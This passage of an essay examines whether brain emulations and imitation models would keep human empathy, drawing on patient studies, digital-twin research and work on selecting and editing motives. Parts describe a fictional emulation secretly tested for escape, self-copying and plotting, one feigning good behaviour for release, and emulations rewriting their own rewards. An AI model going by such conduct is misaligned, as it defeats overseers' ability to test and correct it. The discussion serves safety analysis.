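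Cortisol deserves at least as much attention from the body's designers. Galli and colleagues cite evidence that people whose cortisol rises more under stress respond less to others' pain, perhaps because people under threat focus on protecting themselves.

### Three possible bodies

A full simulated body would have organs and glands that respond to the brain and to each other. If that body worked, the evidence gives no reason to expect the emulation to have less affect sharing, empathic concern or hostility than the source person. The patients' results suggest that the body's health would matter. An emulation in constant simulated pain might gradually become less concerned about others, as Galli and colleagues' patients perhaps did. Its operators could turn the pain off, but it might then start to underestimate injuries that people don't complain about. Turning pain down without removing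 it may be the best compromise.

Giving an emulation a full body would not settle whether empathy depends on being mortal. An emulation with a backup could feel hunger and pain without being in any danger of dying. Every patient in these studies was mortal, so the studies can't show whether people would still care for each other if they didn't have to fear death. People with psychopathy do show that mortality doesn't guarantee concern for others.

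A simpler simulated body would send the brain constant inputs, such as a steady heartbeat, comfortable fullness, no pain and average hormone levels. The closest comparisons, autonomic failure and insensitivity to pain, suggest somewhat weaker affect sharing and fairly normal perspective-taking. Empathic concern would probably survive too, though Chauhan and colleagues' questionnaire doesn't separate it cleanly from affect sharing. A fixed level of cortisol, at least, seems tolerable. People with Addison's disease, whose adrenal glands have failed, take cortisol in tablets and don't get the normal surge in an emergency. Many complain of tiredness, but coldness towards other people is not a recognised symptom.

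If the operators fixed the emulation's hormone levels, the levels they chose would matter more than the fact that they were fixed. For example, if they copied the cortisol level from a blood sample taken on the morning of the scan, it might be high because the source person was stressed about having their brain removed, and the emulation would keep that high level for as long as it ran.

Byrnes's hypothesis suggests a slower problem. In his account, people read others' distress with a predictor that learns from their own. Suppose that this learning depends partly on bodily reactions, and that the emulation's body no longer reacts when something upsets it. The predictor would then gradually learn to expect nothing. If each upset reduced its output by a fraction a, then after n upsets the output would be

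p = p₀(1 − a)ⁿ

where p₀ is the output at the start. With a = 0.001, the output halves after 693 upsets, or in just under a year at two a day. The emulation would still remember everyone it loved, but seeing them suffer would affect it less and less. The weaker responses of Guadagni and colleagues' long-injured patients fit this idea only loosely, since they were weaker to pleasant pictures and not to distressing ones. If the hypothalamus can generate enough distress by itself, the problem would not arise at all.

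The effect of constant inputs on hostility is harder to predict. Anger might feel milder without a pounding heart, but a grudge stored in synapses could survive, and none of the patient studies measured spite or hatred. If an emulation's sympathy faded while its grudges stayed the same, it would become more dangerous even if its anger did not increase.

The third option is to connect no body, which would probably be much worse than either of the others. A brainstem that receives no signal from the pressure sensors in the arteries responds as it would to a massive loss of blood. Carbon dioxide can also cause panic, even without a working amygdala. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues had three women with damage to both amygdalae breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, and all three panicked, including one who was famous for her fearlessness. Engineers would have to enter some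 value for carbon dioxide, and a careless choice might make the emulation feel that it was suffocating.

Leaving out sex hormones would probably do less harm. Doctors often reduce testosterone to almost nothing in men with prostate cancer. These men commonly lose sexual desire, and some become depressed, but they don't generally stop loving their families.

An emulation without a simulated body might feel as if it were suffocating and losing blood for hours or years. Someone who feels that they are dying has little attention to spare for anyone else, so affect sharing and concern would probably both collapse, even if the synapses preserved the person's dispositions. The emulation might lash out or withdraw completely, and no patient's condition is similar enough to predict which. Even a crude simulated body with a steady pulse and normal blood gases should prevent the worst of this, and it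 would need very little computing power compared with the brain.

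## Emulations trained on data or assembled from several brains

A detailed model of one person's brain may not be possible for a long time, so builders might try something easier. They could train a neural network to behave like a particular person, average the scans of many people into one brain, or build a new mind that learns as a brain does but has none of its innate drives. Any of these might talk and work like a human being. But the copying argument assumes that the model reproduces the causal organisation of one person's brain, so it gives little reason to expect any of them to have that person's feelings.

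### Learning to imitate a person

To imitate somebody, a network needs records of what that person did in many situations, such as letters, logs of their choices, films of their movements or recordings of their brain activity. The network takes in each situation and predicts what the person did. A scoring rule measures the error, and the training software slightly changes the network's internal numbers so its next prediction should be a little better. The software repeats this process millions of times.

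Distillation works the same way, except that the records come from another model. A detailed human emulation might occupy tens of thousands of today's AI chips, so its owners would have good reason to want a cheaper version. They could run the emulation through many situations and train a smaller network to match it. Matching the activity in every brain region would give the network a lot of information from each second of running, including far more about how the emulation produces its words and actions than it would get from matching the words and actions alone.

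Suppose engineers train a network on 10,000 situations from a woman's life, and in 20 of them she gave something up to help a stranger who would never find out. A network that gets only those 20 wrong still scores 99.8 per cent. The engineers could give the 20 situations more weight, but they would have to think of this beforehand and do the same for the occasions when she was cruel.

Even a perfect score doesn't show why the network behaves as it does. It might comfort crying colleagues only because kind words usually follow crying in the records, and then ignore a colleague who is desperate but jokes about it.

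Slow changes in character are harder to capture than a few seconds of behaviour, which may be fairly easy to distil. To teach the network how the woman forgives people or turns against them, the engineers would need records covering months or years. If those records came from an emulation, it would first have to live through being betrayed.

### Digital twins of living people

Researchers have already tried a simple form of imitation by giving a language model information about one person and asking it to answer as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin, though it contains no model of the person's brain.

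The best-known attempt is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, then repeated these two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice. In the original 2024 version, the AI twins built from the interviews predicted answers to a long-running social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own.

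A 2026 revision uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares twins given only basic facts, such as age, race and politics, with twins given the full interview and survey answers.

| | Twin with basic facts | Twin with interview and surveys | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality scores (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
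| Choices in money games (average error from 0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The games are the most informative about empathy, because kindness in them costs money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say. Knowing someone's life story did not help the twins predict that person's choices in the games. Guessing the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, about the same as that of the best-informed twins. The twins' choices were also closer to the most profitable ones than people's choices were.

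Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers and choices. Its error in the games fell to 0.24, but it did this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. It also contributed more generously than people do. None of the games let players pay to hurt someone, so the results don't show whether a twin would reproduce its human's spite.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built language-model twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the people with their twins in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. Measured by how close the answers were on the answer scale, the twins were 74.8 per cent accurate, compared with 73.4 per cent for the same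 model given no information about the person and 62.9 per cent for random answers.

The twins did relatively well on questions about conflict and helping others. They did worse when one answer was more socially acceptable, and they seemed to choose that answer too often. They were also more likely than their humans to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. Peng and colleagues suggest that such biases come from the underlying language model's training, either on text or, later, on people's ratings of its answers. On average, the twins' answers were closer to that model's own answers than to their humans'.

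Better data and newer models have reduced this last problem. In the 2026 revision, the best-informed twins agreed with their own human on 73 per cent of survey answers and with a generic simulation on 64 per cent. But if both studies' other findings held for the same twin, it would be more trusting than the original when answering questions and more calculating when playing for money. A twin of a spiteful man would probably seem too pleasant. That pleasantness would come from the language model, so a company could make the twin nastier by using a nastier model.

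### Adding brain recordings and a body

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* evaluates a more ambitious proposal, the embodied digital twin. Engineers would first train a network on brain recordings to predict activity from one moment to the next, much as a language model predicts the next word. They would then connect it to a virtual body and senses, so that its actions changed what it perceived. Finally, they would train it further in a virtual world to prepare it for situations missing from the recordings.

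Brain data might rule out many of the wrong ways to imitate a person. Many networks could produce roughly the right behaviour, but fewer could also produce the right brain activity, and a larger share of those might have human motives. In one encouraging experiment, researchers trained a network to move a simulated rat's body as real rats had moved, and the network's internal activity resembled activity in the rats' own movement circuits.

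That may be easier for walking than for kindness. The mechanics of a rat's body limit how its legs can be controlled, whereas people can say something comforting out of concern, habit or a wish to be liked. According to the review itself, the idea that brain data would narrow the choice towards safe behaviour needs careful examination.

The available recordings are also a poor match for the task. Public archives contain around 100,000 hours of neural data, and the largest share comes from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, whom doctors often monitored for a week at a time. Patients have few opportunities to harm a rival while in hospital, and the electrodes seldom reach the hypothalamus. Most single-neuron recordings come from zebrafish and mice. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* compares these gaps in the data to the rare road events that self-driving cars handle badly.

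Training in the virtual world could fill some of the gaps, but the trainers would choose what to reward. If they rewarded the twin for finishing tasks quickly, it might learn to step over someone who had fallen, even if its source person would have stopped.

The review recommends a test in which judges decide whether a virtual animal behaves as a real one might in a range of environments, without requiring it to do exactly what a particular animal did. This would also be a sensible way to test a human twin's character, provided the test included opportunities to be cruel.

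### Emma, a mind averaged from thousands of brains

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) give a detailed fictional example of merging many brains, in which a company called OpenMind creates an emulation named Emma in 2080. They use her story to argue that making such a mind safe could wrong it in many ways, and they don't present it as a forecast.

OpenMind scans thousands of high-functioning volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to the average across their brains. At first her processing has little coherence, and she can hardly be said to believe or want anything. The engineers adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone who is dreaming or psychotic. She needs about another million such years before she can think consistently.

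Averaging might cause such trouble because matching cells can do different jobs in different brains. Suppose that in Anna's brain, cell 1 responds to friends and makes her want to help, while cell 2 responds to enemies and makes her want to fight. In Ben's brain, the two cells have each other's jobs. Both people want to help friends and fight enemies. But in the average of their brains, each cell responds equally to friends and enemies and pushes equally towards helping and fighting, so the merged brain can't treat friends and enemies differently.

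This problem would be worst in the cortex, where experience largely determines what each cell comes to represent. Genes lay out the hypothalamus and brainstem more consistently, so averaging might work better there. A merged brain could therefore start with something like human drives but no friends, enemies or memories. If the engineers could first match up cells by what they do, more of what the volunteers had learned would survive. The volunteers' private grudges would mostly cancel out, since each concerns a different person, but a prejudice that most of them shared would remain.

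Once Emma can think, OpenMind secretly tests her values by putting her in virtual situations where her goals conflict with humanity's interests. It often lets her believe she has escaped into the real world and has chances to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, the engineers erase her memory of it, adjust her parameters and test her again. They also regularly erase her memory when she behaves well, in case she has begun to plan against them.

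The company keeps its tests secret because Emma can understand her situation, and if she knew about a test she could behave well just to get released, as a prisoner might. In the later, harsher stages, an automated system causes her stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. The company also tests whether her goals survive exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, adjusts her until they mostly do, and makes her averse to thinking about her own values.

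By the end, Emma holds her values deeply and they feel like her own, but they come much more from OpenMind's tests than from the volunteers. Even if the volunteers were all kind, that might have made little difference. If the tests reward her for not harming people, she might learn to care about them or only to avoid certain choices, and Bradley and Saad don't say which.

### Whether empathy comes free with learning

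*NeuroAI for AI Safety* favours copying only selected properties of the human brain, such as the capacity to cooperate. Some builders might go further and keep a learning system like the cortex but replace the innate social drives with a few simple rewards, such as one for avoiding damage. The resulting mind might have no reason to care about people, though it would have no built-in reason to hate them.

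Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks it might care anyway. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he describes a brain as learning a world model, which represents what is happening, and a reward model, which predicts how good or bad each situation will be. The reward model rates new situations by their similarity to familiar ones. The world model probably represents "my hand is hurt" and "her hand is hurt" in similar ways, because keeping completely separate concepts for oneself and for others would be wasteful. Empathy, on this account, is in effect a mistake by the reward model, which tends to rate her injury as bad too because its representation resembles that of one's own.

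*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* reaches a similar view for a different reason. It proposes that people's models of themselves developed from circuits that evolved to model other apes, so people feel for anyone who seems similar to them unless something switches the feeling off.

Millidge's account predicts that people should empathise most with those who resemble them, and that nearly all mammals should show some empathy. The evidence broadly fits both predictions. People feel more for members of their own group and for animals more closely related to humans, and rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. But these findings don't favour this account over the view that empathy evolved because it was useful, since an animal would benefit from caring about its family and group.

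Byrnes disagrees with Millidge in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He points out that tofu and feta look alike, but an adult who loves one doesn't end up loving the other by mistake, because they can taste the difference at the first bite. Similarly, when Byrnes's friend Ahmed eats tofu, Byrnes tastes nothing and stays hungry, so his brain should quickly learn that Ahmed's meals don't reward him.

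The same correction would apply to pain. Imagine a simple learner whose reward model notices two things, "a hand is getting hurt" and "it's my hand". Each has a weight, and the predicted pain is the sum of the weights that apply. A real injury to the learner's own hand causes pain of 1, and seeing someone else's injury causes none. After each event, every weight that applied changes by

0.2 × (actual pain − predicted pain)

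At first the learner has only hurt its own hand. The two features have always appeared together, so each has a weight of 0.5. Then it sees a stranger trap a hand in a door. Only "a hand is getting hurt" applies, so it predicts pain of 0.5 and flinches, as Millidge would expect. But no pain arrives, and that feature's weight falls to 0.4. When the learner next hurts its own hand, it predicts 0.9, feels 1, and raises both weights by 0.02. If it keeps alternating between seeing a stranger's injury and suffering its own, its predictions change as follows.

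| Injuries of each kind | Predicted pain when another is hurt | Predicted pain when it is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 50 | Under 0.01 | 1.00 |

After 50 injuries of each kind, the learner's perspective-taking is intact, so it still recognizes that the stranger is in pain, but its affect sharing is gone, so the stranger's pain no longer bothers it. A real brain has far more features to work with and wouldn't match these numbers, but it would have just as much evidence that other people's injuries don't hurt it.

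In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes explains that watching someone take a punch in the stomach probably activates some of the same neurons as being punched, and so sends a weak signal to cringe. He thinks such signals feed innate mechanisms like the compassion / spite circuit, and that the brain stops correcting them while a person is thinking of someone else. If the learner's prediction for the stranger were protected from correction in the same way, it would stay at 0.5 for life.

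Byrnes also put the objection to Millidge, with the example of watching somebody eat chocolate. Millidge replied that people do become less sensitive with experience. He suggested that where they don't, another part of the brain might detect whether the feeling concerns a friend or an enemy and issue a reward accordingly. This is close to Byrnes's view. The two now seem to disagree mainly about how much empathy would last without that extra mechanism. Byrnes has the better argument, because a brief flinch that the learner keeps correcting can't explain why some people accept torture to protect others.

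One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the right surroundings could sustain empathy instead. If a young animal eats only when its companions are well, their well-being predicts its own, so the reward model has no error to correct. Some evidence from people supports this. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments with 1,500 US adults, in which people could learn that another person's happiness predicted money for themselves. According to USC Dornsife, where the researchers work, participants came to care more about that person, and the small effect lasted after the rewards stopped.

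Byrnes is sceptical that such learning would last. He points out that he wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. A mind that was kind because kindness was rewarded would presumably adapt just as easily when the rewards stopped. The online experiments can't settle this, because their participants already had human drives, and a new concern for someone may have lasted because those drives came to sustain it.

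The same sort of learning could also produce something like malice. If two such minds competed for the same computer chips, each might learn to welcome the other's failures. But without innate drives to sustain it, this hostility should fade when the competition ended. Leaving out the drives would therefore most likely produce a mind that understands people well but is indifferent to them, except when they help or hinder it.

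### What upbringing adds

Builders could put the innate drives back and let the mind grow up from infancy, but it would then need something to learn from. Children who spent their first years in institutions with very little individual care give some idea of what happens without it.

The best evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, it began in 2001 with 136 children from six Romanian institutions, who were 22 months old on average. The researchers drew names from a hat to decide who would go to trained foster families and who would stay in ordinary care. Because the draw was random, later differences between the two groups should mostly reflect the care they received. The researchers also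 followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of research on children in care, reports a study of the Bucharest children at age 12. Humphreys and colleagues asked caregivers about the children's callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Children in the ordinary-care group were 7.2 times more likely to score above the cut-off for a high level of these traits. The effect was stronger in boys, for whom it also depended partly on how caregivers had responded to their distress at age three and a half, but not on how warm the caregivers had been.

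This result is tentative because the two groups' scores did not differ significantly when the researchers compared the full range instead of using a cut-off. Many children in the ordinary-care group had also left the institutions by then, which may have reduced the difference between the groups. The finding about distress is still relevant to Byrnes's proposal that children learn to read other people's distress from their own. If that is right, a child whose crying never brings anyone might learn something different about what distress means, though the trial did not test this.

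Deprivation seems to affect more than concern for others. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the fostered children were less irritable at 16. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* links deprivation to later depression and social problems through its effects on how children learn associations. Some of the damage may therefore be to learning itself, and researchers can't be sure that the children's innate drives were unharmed.

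An emulation of an adult would already contain the effects of its source person's upbringing, good or bad. A mind grown from infancy would lack them, as would one like Emma if averaging had scrambled what her volunteers learned as children. OpenMind's engineers respond to Emma's distress mainly by checking whether it has changed her goals. It is also unclear whether builders could make up for a bad start later. In a study described in the review of children in care, six weeks of compassion training made no significant difference to callous-unemotional traits in foster children aged about 15.

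## Choosing the person, selecting copies and editing motives

A faithful emulation would start out about as kind or cruel as the person scanned, so the simplest way to influence its motives is to choose that person carefully. This choice would matter more than most hiring decisions, because the owners could make thousands of workers from a single scan.

### How much people differ

Psychopathy is a combination of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 per cent were psychopathic. The figure was 1.2 per cent with the strictest method, an interview and records check that psychologists developed in prisons. Psychopathy is probably a matter of degree, so the result depends on the cutoff researchers choose.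 The rate was higher among men and in samples from business organisations.

Sadism means enjoying other people's suffering. It often goes together with psychopathy, and *Sadism and Personality Disorders* reports that researchers who studied large community samples thought the two might be a single trait. But Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) found a difference when they gave volunteers the chance to hurt an innocent person. When hurting the person was easy, people with various unpleasant traits did it, but only the sadists were willing to work for the chance, which fits the definition of spite.

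Milder spite may be fairly common. *What is malevolence?* examines a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. About 21 per cent agreed that they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would get two. Almost 17 per cent said they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant joining them in hell, and about 12 per cent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Nobody had to take a real punch, so these answers may overstate how many people would act spitefully. But people also hide such feelings in surveys. A copy of a randomly chosen adult would have a fair chance of including a spiteful streak.

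Genes account for some of these differences. Their share of the differences between people in a population is called heritability. Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) combined twin studies in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* and found a heritability of 48 per cent for sharing others' emotions and 27 per cent for understanding them. A study of 1,912 Swedish teenagers, described in NEJM Clinician, found a heritability of between 33 and 53 per cent for psychopathic traits.

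A scan would copy a person's temperament whether it came from genes or upbringing, so heritability matters mainly to anyone hoping to choose a source person with a DNA test. That doesn't look feasible. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* covered 46,861 people and found no single genetic variant reliably linked to empathy. Common variants together accounted for only 11 per cent of the differences. Women scored higher than men by 0.65 standard deviations, but a randomly chosen man would still outscore a randomly chosen woman about a third of the time. Since neither DNA nor sex is a reliable guide to a person's empathy, the people running the project would have to get to know the candidates.

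### Whom to scan

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose choosing a friendly, charitable volunteer who dislikes conflict, has been happy for a long time, cares about other people's welfare and isn't much interested in power. They would exclude anyone under 21 or over 65, people convicted of violent crimes, the project's own staff and their relatives, and people with certain diagnoses, including antisocial personality disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Excluding people with the last two is crude if the aim is to avoid malice.

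Applicants would first fill in a form and then sit a series of deliberately tedious tests. The finalists would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed. This last stage is the most useful because kindness is much harder to fake over months of living together than on a questionnaire. Feygin and colleagues would also prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of the emulations turned out badly.

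The diagnoses on their list might miss the most dangerous people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, warn that such people have good self-control and know how to seem decent, so they rarely see a psychiatrist or go to prison. Althaus and Baumann worry about people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who combined cruelty with a talent for gaining power. If such a person became the source of the first emulations, many powerful minds might share that cruelty, and an uploaded dictator might never die.

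Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests of malevolence that clever people can't cheat, perhaps using brain scans to look for pleasure at others' pain, but no such test exists. It would also have to distinguish sadists from ordinary people with a grievance, such as the men whose brain's reward regions became more active when an unfair player got a shock.

Even an imperfect test would help. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer, 45 of them are psychopathic, and a test rejects 90 per cent of the psychopaths and 10 per cent of everyone else. About 864 candidates remain, of whom four or five are psychopathic, so the rate falls from 4.5 to about 0.5 per cent. Rejecting some suitable candidates hardly matters, because the project needs only a few people.

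### Who would volunteer

That calculation assumes that psychopaths volunteer no more often than anyone else. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to use others coldly for one's own ends, were more likely to approve of mind uploading. Psychopathy was connected to approval only through Machiavellianism, according to Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology*. The study is only weak evidence about who would volunteer, since it mainly measured whether people thought uploading was morally acceptable, and people can approve of uploading without wanting to be uploaded. Fear of death also predicts approval, according to *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, and most people who fear death are harmless.

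Present scanning methods would destroy the brain, although Feygin and colleagues assume that the source person survives and worry about that person's privacy afterwards. A contented person of 40 with a loving family would have a lot to lose, so the ideal candidate is probably the least likely to agree. People who are already dying would have less to lose, and there is no reason to think they are less kind than others, though some illnesses damage the brain.

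Some healthy people might volunteer because they thought it would help humanity. The nearest comparison is people who give a kidney to a stranger. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 such donors and found that their amygdalas responded more strongly to frightened faces than those of 20 other people. But kidney donors very rarely die from the operation, so they may not resemble people who would volunteer knowing that their brains would be destroyed.

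A project might also take whoever was available. In the early 1990s, the US National Library of Medicine wanted a male body to slice and photograph for a digital atlas of human anatomy. It used Joseph Jernigan, a murderer executed in Texas, who had agreed to donate his body to science. His character, which was irrelevant to an atlas, would matter a great deal in an emulation.

### Selection among copies

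The average motives of a population of emulations can change even if their owners never edit them. Copies of one person start out identical but then have different experiences, and a company might also run copies of several people. If the company keeps some emulations and deletes others, the motives of those it keeps will become more common.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 emulations, and half of them stop to help when a colleague is struggling. Because of this, each helper completes only 90 tasks a week, while each of the others completes 100. The help prevents mistakes that would have cost the company another 18 tasks per helper, but the company's records don't credit this to anyone. Every week, the company makes new copies in proportion to the number of tasks each emulation completed, and deletes enough of the old ones to keep the total at 1,000. The ratio of helpers to non-helpers starts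 at 1 and falls by a tenth each week, so after n weeks it is

helpers ÷ non-helpers = 0.9ⁿ

If the company puts helpers and non-helpers in separate teams and copies whole teams in proportion to everything they contribute, each helper counts for 90 + 18 = 108 tasks and each non-helper for 100. The ratio of helpers to non-helpers then grows by 8 per cent a week.

| Weeks | Helpers, if the company copies individuals | Helpers, if it copies teams |
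|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 68% |
| 20 | 11% | 82% |
| 40 | 1% | 96% |

The same workers become either much less or much more helpful as a group, depending on what the company counts. Keeping only the highest-ranked emulations could even favour spite, because one that gave up two of its own tasks to make a rival lose five would gain three tasks on that rival. The effect of selecting for obedience would depend on the orders. If the owner sometimes told emulations to hurt people and deleted those that refused, the kindest would probably disappear first.

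Hanson described the economic pressure behind this kind of selection in a 1994 article in the magazine Extropy. Copying an emulation would be cheap, so wages would fall to about the lowest that any suitable emulation would accept. Copies of the few people who were capable, willing to work for very little, and still glad to be alive would soon make up most of the population. Investors might speed this up by lending to people whose values were extreme or easy to change. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a family of copies the best long-term return, and thought the desire to have children would become a poor investment.

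Hanson developed the idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which copies of fewer than a thousand people do most of the work. Owners choose these people mainly for their productivity, and many copies exist only for a short task before they end or retire to a slower speed. Kindness would survive in such an economy if it made teams work better or customers happier, but an emulation that spent its evenings visiting a sick friend might lose out to one that didn't. Spite that brought no return would waste money, but a reputation for revenge might be profitable if it discouraged cheating.

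Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects a more extreme result. A company could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could also try different kinds of education on thousands of copies and use those that did best as the starting point for the next round. Emulations that minded being deleted would make this harder, so Shulman thinks competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

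The regular deletions might reduce some kinds of hostility, because an emulation that lives for an afternoon has no time to develop a grudge. Its owners could also choose a saved copy that felt friendly towards everyone. But the members would be loyal to the group, which need not make them kind to outsiders. In Shulman's example, a superorganism can destroy a rival country in a surprise attack, but the retaliation will kill 90 per cent of its own members. Ordinary people would be horrified by such losses, but the superorganism could treat them as routine and make new copies afterwards, and it could launch the attack without hating anyone.

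Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that emulations could get most of these benefits from property, contracts and trade. Copies doing different jobs would develop different values, and keeping those values the same would be expensive. Evolution has already adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility. I find Hanson's reply more convincing for ordinary work, where firms already get along without complete devotion, though an army might well accept the drawbacks to get it. If Hanson is right, selection would leave more of the original motives in place, including affection and resentment toward colleagues.

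### Editing motives directly

Owners who could not get the motives they wanted by choosing a person or selecting copies might try to change an emulation's motives. They could imitate a drug by changing how the model neurons respond to a neuromodulator. They could also alter the reward signals, switch circuits on or off, or train the emulation with rewards and punishments. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but the owners could delete the failures and try again from the same saved copy.

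Drugs can change how much people care about others' pain, though not very selectively. In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 175 healthy volunteers a drug or a placebo and let them earn money by accepting electric shocks for themselves or for a stranger. On the placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, raised both amounts by around 70 per cent, to about 60 and 73 pence, so it seems to have made people more averse to pain in general. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, removed the extra concern for the stranger.

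In a 2014 study, Cédric Hysek and colleagues gave MDMA (ecstasy) to 32 volunteers. The drug increased emotional empathy and generosity, at least in the men, but made volunteers worse at recognising negative emotions in faces. An emulation on simulated MDMA might be very affectionate towards a friend without noticing that the friend was frightened.

Surgeons have tried to reduce severe aggression with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver continuous electrical pulses. In 2013 Angelo Franzini and colleagues reported that six of seven patients improved after stimulation of the posterior hypothalamus. Flavia Venetucci Gouveia and colleagues later pooled data on 33 patients from several hospitals and found that 91 per cent improved. These patients had not responded to other treatments, and many had severe intellectual disabilities. Most of the studies had no placebo comparison,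 and because they measured outbursts, they don't show whether anyone became kinder.

The operation can go badly wrong. When Jean Schoenen and colleagues tried stimulating the same region in six people with cluster headaches, one had a panic attack during surgery and another died of a brain haemorrhage. Small errors in position can also cause harm. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became deeply depressed within seconds when they stimulated a point two millimetres below the one that relieved her symptoms. She recovered within about 90 seconds after they stopped.

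Editing an emulation would avoid some of the problems of brain surgery, because an emulation can't bleed and engineers could change one cell without touching its neighbours. But they would still need to know which cells to change.

Training avoids this difficulty because the brain makes the changes itself. In 2013 Helen Weng and colleagues had 41 people practise for half an hour a day for two weeks. Some practised wishing others well, and the rest learned to think differently about upsetting events. Everyone then watched one player treat another unfairly, and could spend up to $5 to make the unfair player hand over twice what they spent. The compassion group spent an average of $1.14, compared with 62 cents in the other group. The difference in behaviour was modest, and some people may have paid partly to punish the unfair player.

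A 2018 review by Ute Kreplin and colleagues found that meditation increased compassion only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, or when the comparison group did nothing. It found no effect on aggression or prejudice. Willoughby Britton and colleagues interviewed 96 people who had taken mindfulness courses and found that 6 to 14 per cent had lasting bad effects from meditation.

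Training can also teach something its designers did not intend. From the late 1960s, a secure psychiatric hospital in Ontario put offenders through years of intensive group therapy meant to develop empathy and responsibility. Marnie Rice and colleagues later found that 77 per cent of the treated psychopaths committed another violent offence, compared with 55 per cent of similar men who had gone to prison. Among offenders who were not psychopaths, the rates were 22 per cent for the treated men and 39 per cent for those sent to prison. The hospital had not assigned the men at random, but Rice and colleagues suspected that the therapy had taught the psychopaths to read people better, which they then used to exploit them. An emulation rewarded for sounding compassionate might learn to do the same.

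### Removing empathy or adding hatred

Byrnes's hypothesis suggests a possible, more precise edit. Tom enjoyed seeing Ruth cry because his friend-or-enemy value for her was −0.6. If engineers made zero the lowest possible value, he would no longer enjoy her misery but would feel the same about his friends.

Adding 0.7 to everyone's value would go further. Ruth's would rise to +0.1, so Tom would feel slightly sorry for her. But the value of a swindler he rightly distrusted would also rise, from −0.5 to +0.2, and the swindler might find Tom easier to cheat. Even the smaller edit could make Tom easier to exploit, because he might lose the desire to stand up to people who treated him badly.

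The engineers could use the same access to remove or reverse Tom's concern for others. If they set the value for everyone to zero, he would understand people as well as before but not care what happened to them. If they set it to −1 for one nationality, he would get a reward of 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.8) = +0.40 from the same amount of distress in any of its members, although none of them had ever harmed him. An army might want soldiers like that, and a debt collector might want staff who didn't care when debtors cried. Tom could probably find reasons for his new hatred, as people do for theirs, and might not suspect that anyone had edited him.

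Neither kind of edit is possible while nobody knows which neurons would hold this value. Anyone who learned enough to make emulations reliably kinder would probably also know how to make them cruel.

### Emulations that edit themselves

An emulation with access to its own settings might change them to make itself more comfortable. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) expects some minds to learn to modify their reward mechanisms to get more reward over time, and he thinks people have already begun to do so. He warns that a mind without a fixed purpose could become nihilistic.

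It would be tempting to reduce sympathy, because it hurts. Suppose an emulation works as a nurse and reduces its distress at others' pain by 5 per cent after each bad shift. After 14 bad shifts, less than half would be left. Each change would seem reasonable at the time, and the nurse might even work better for a while.

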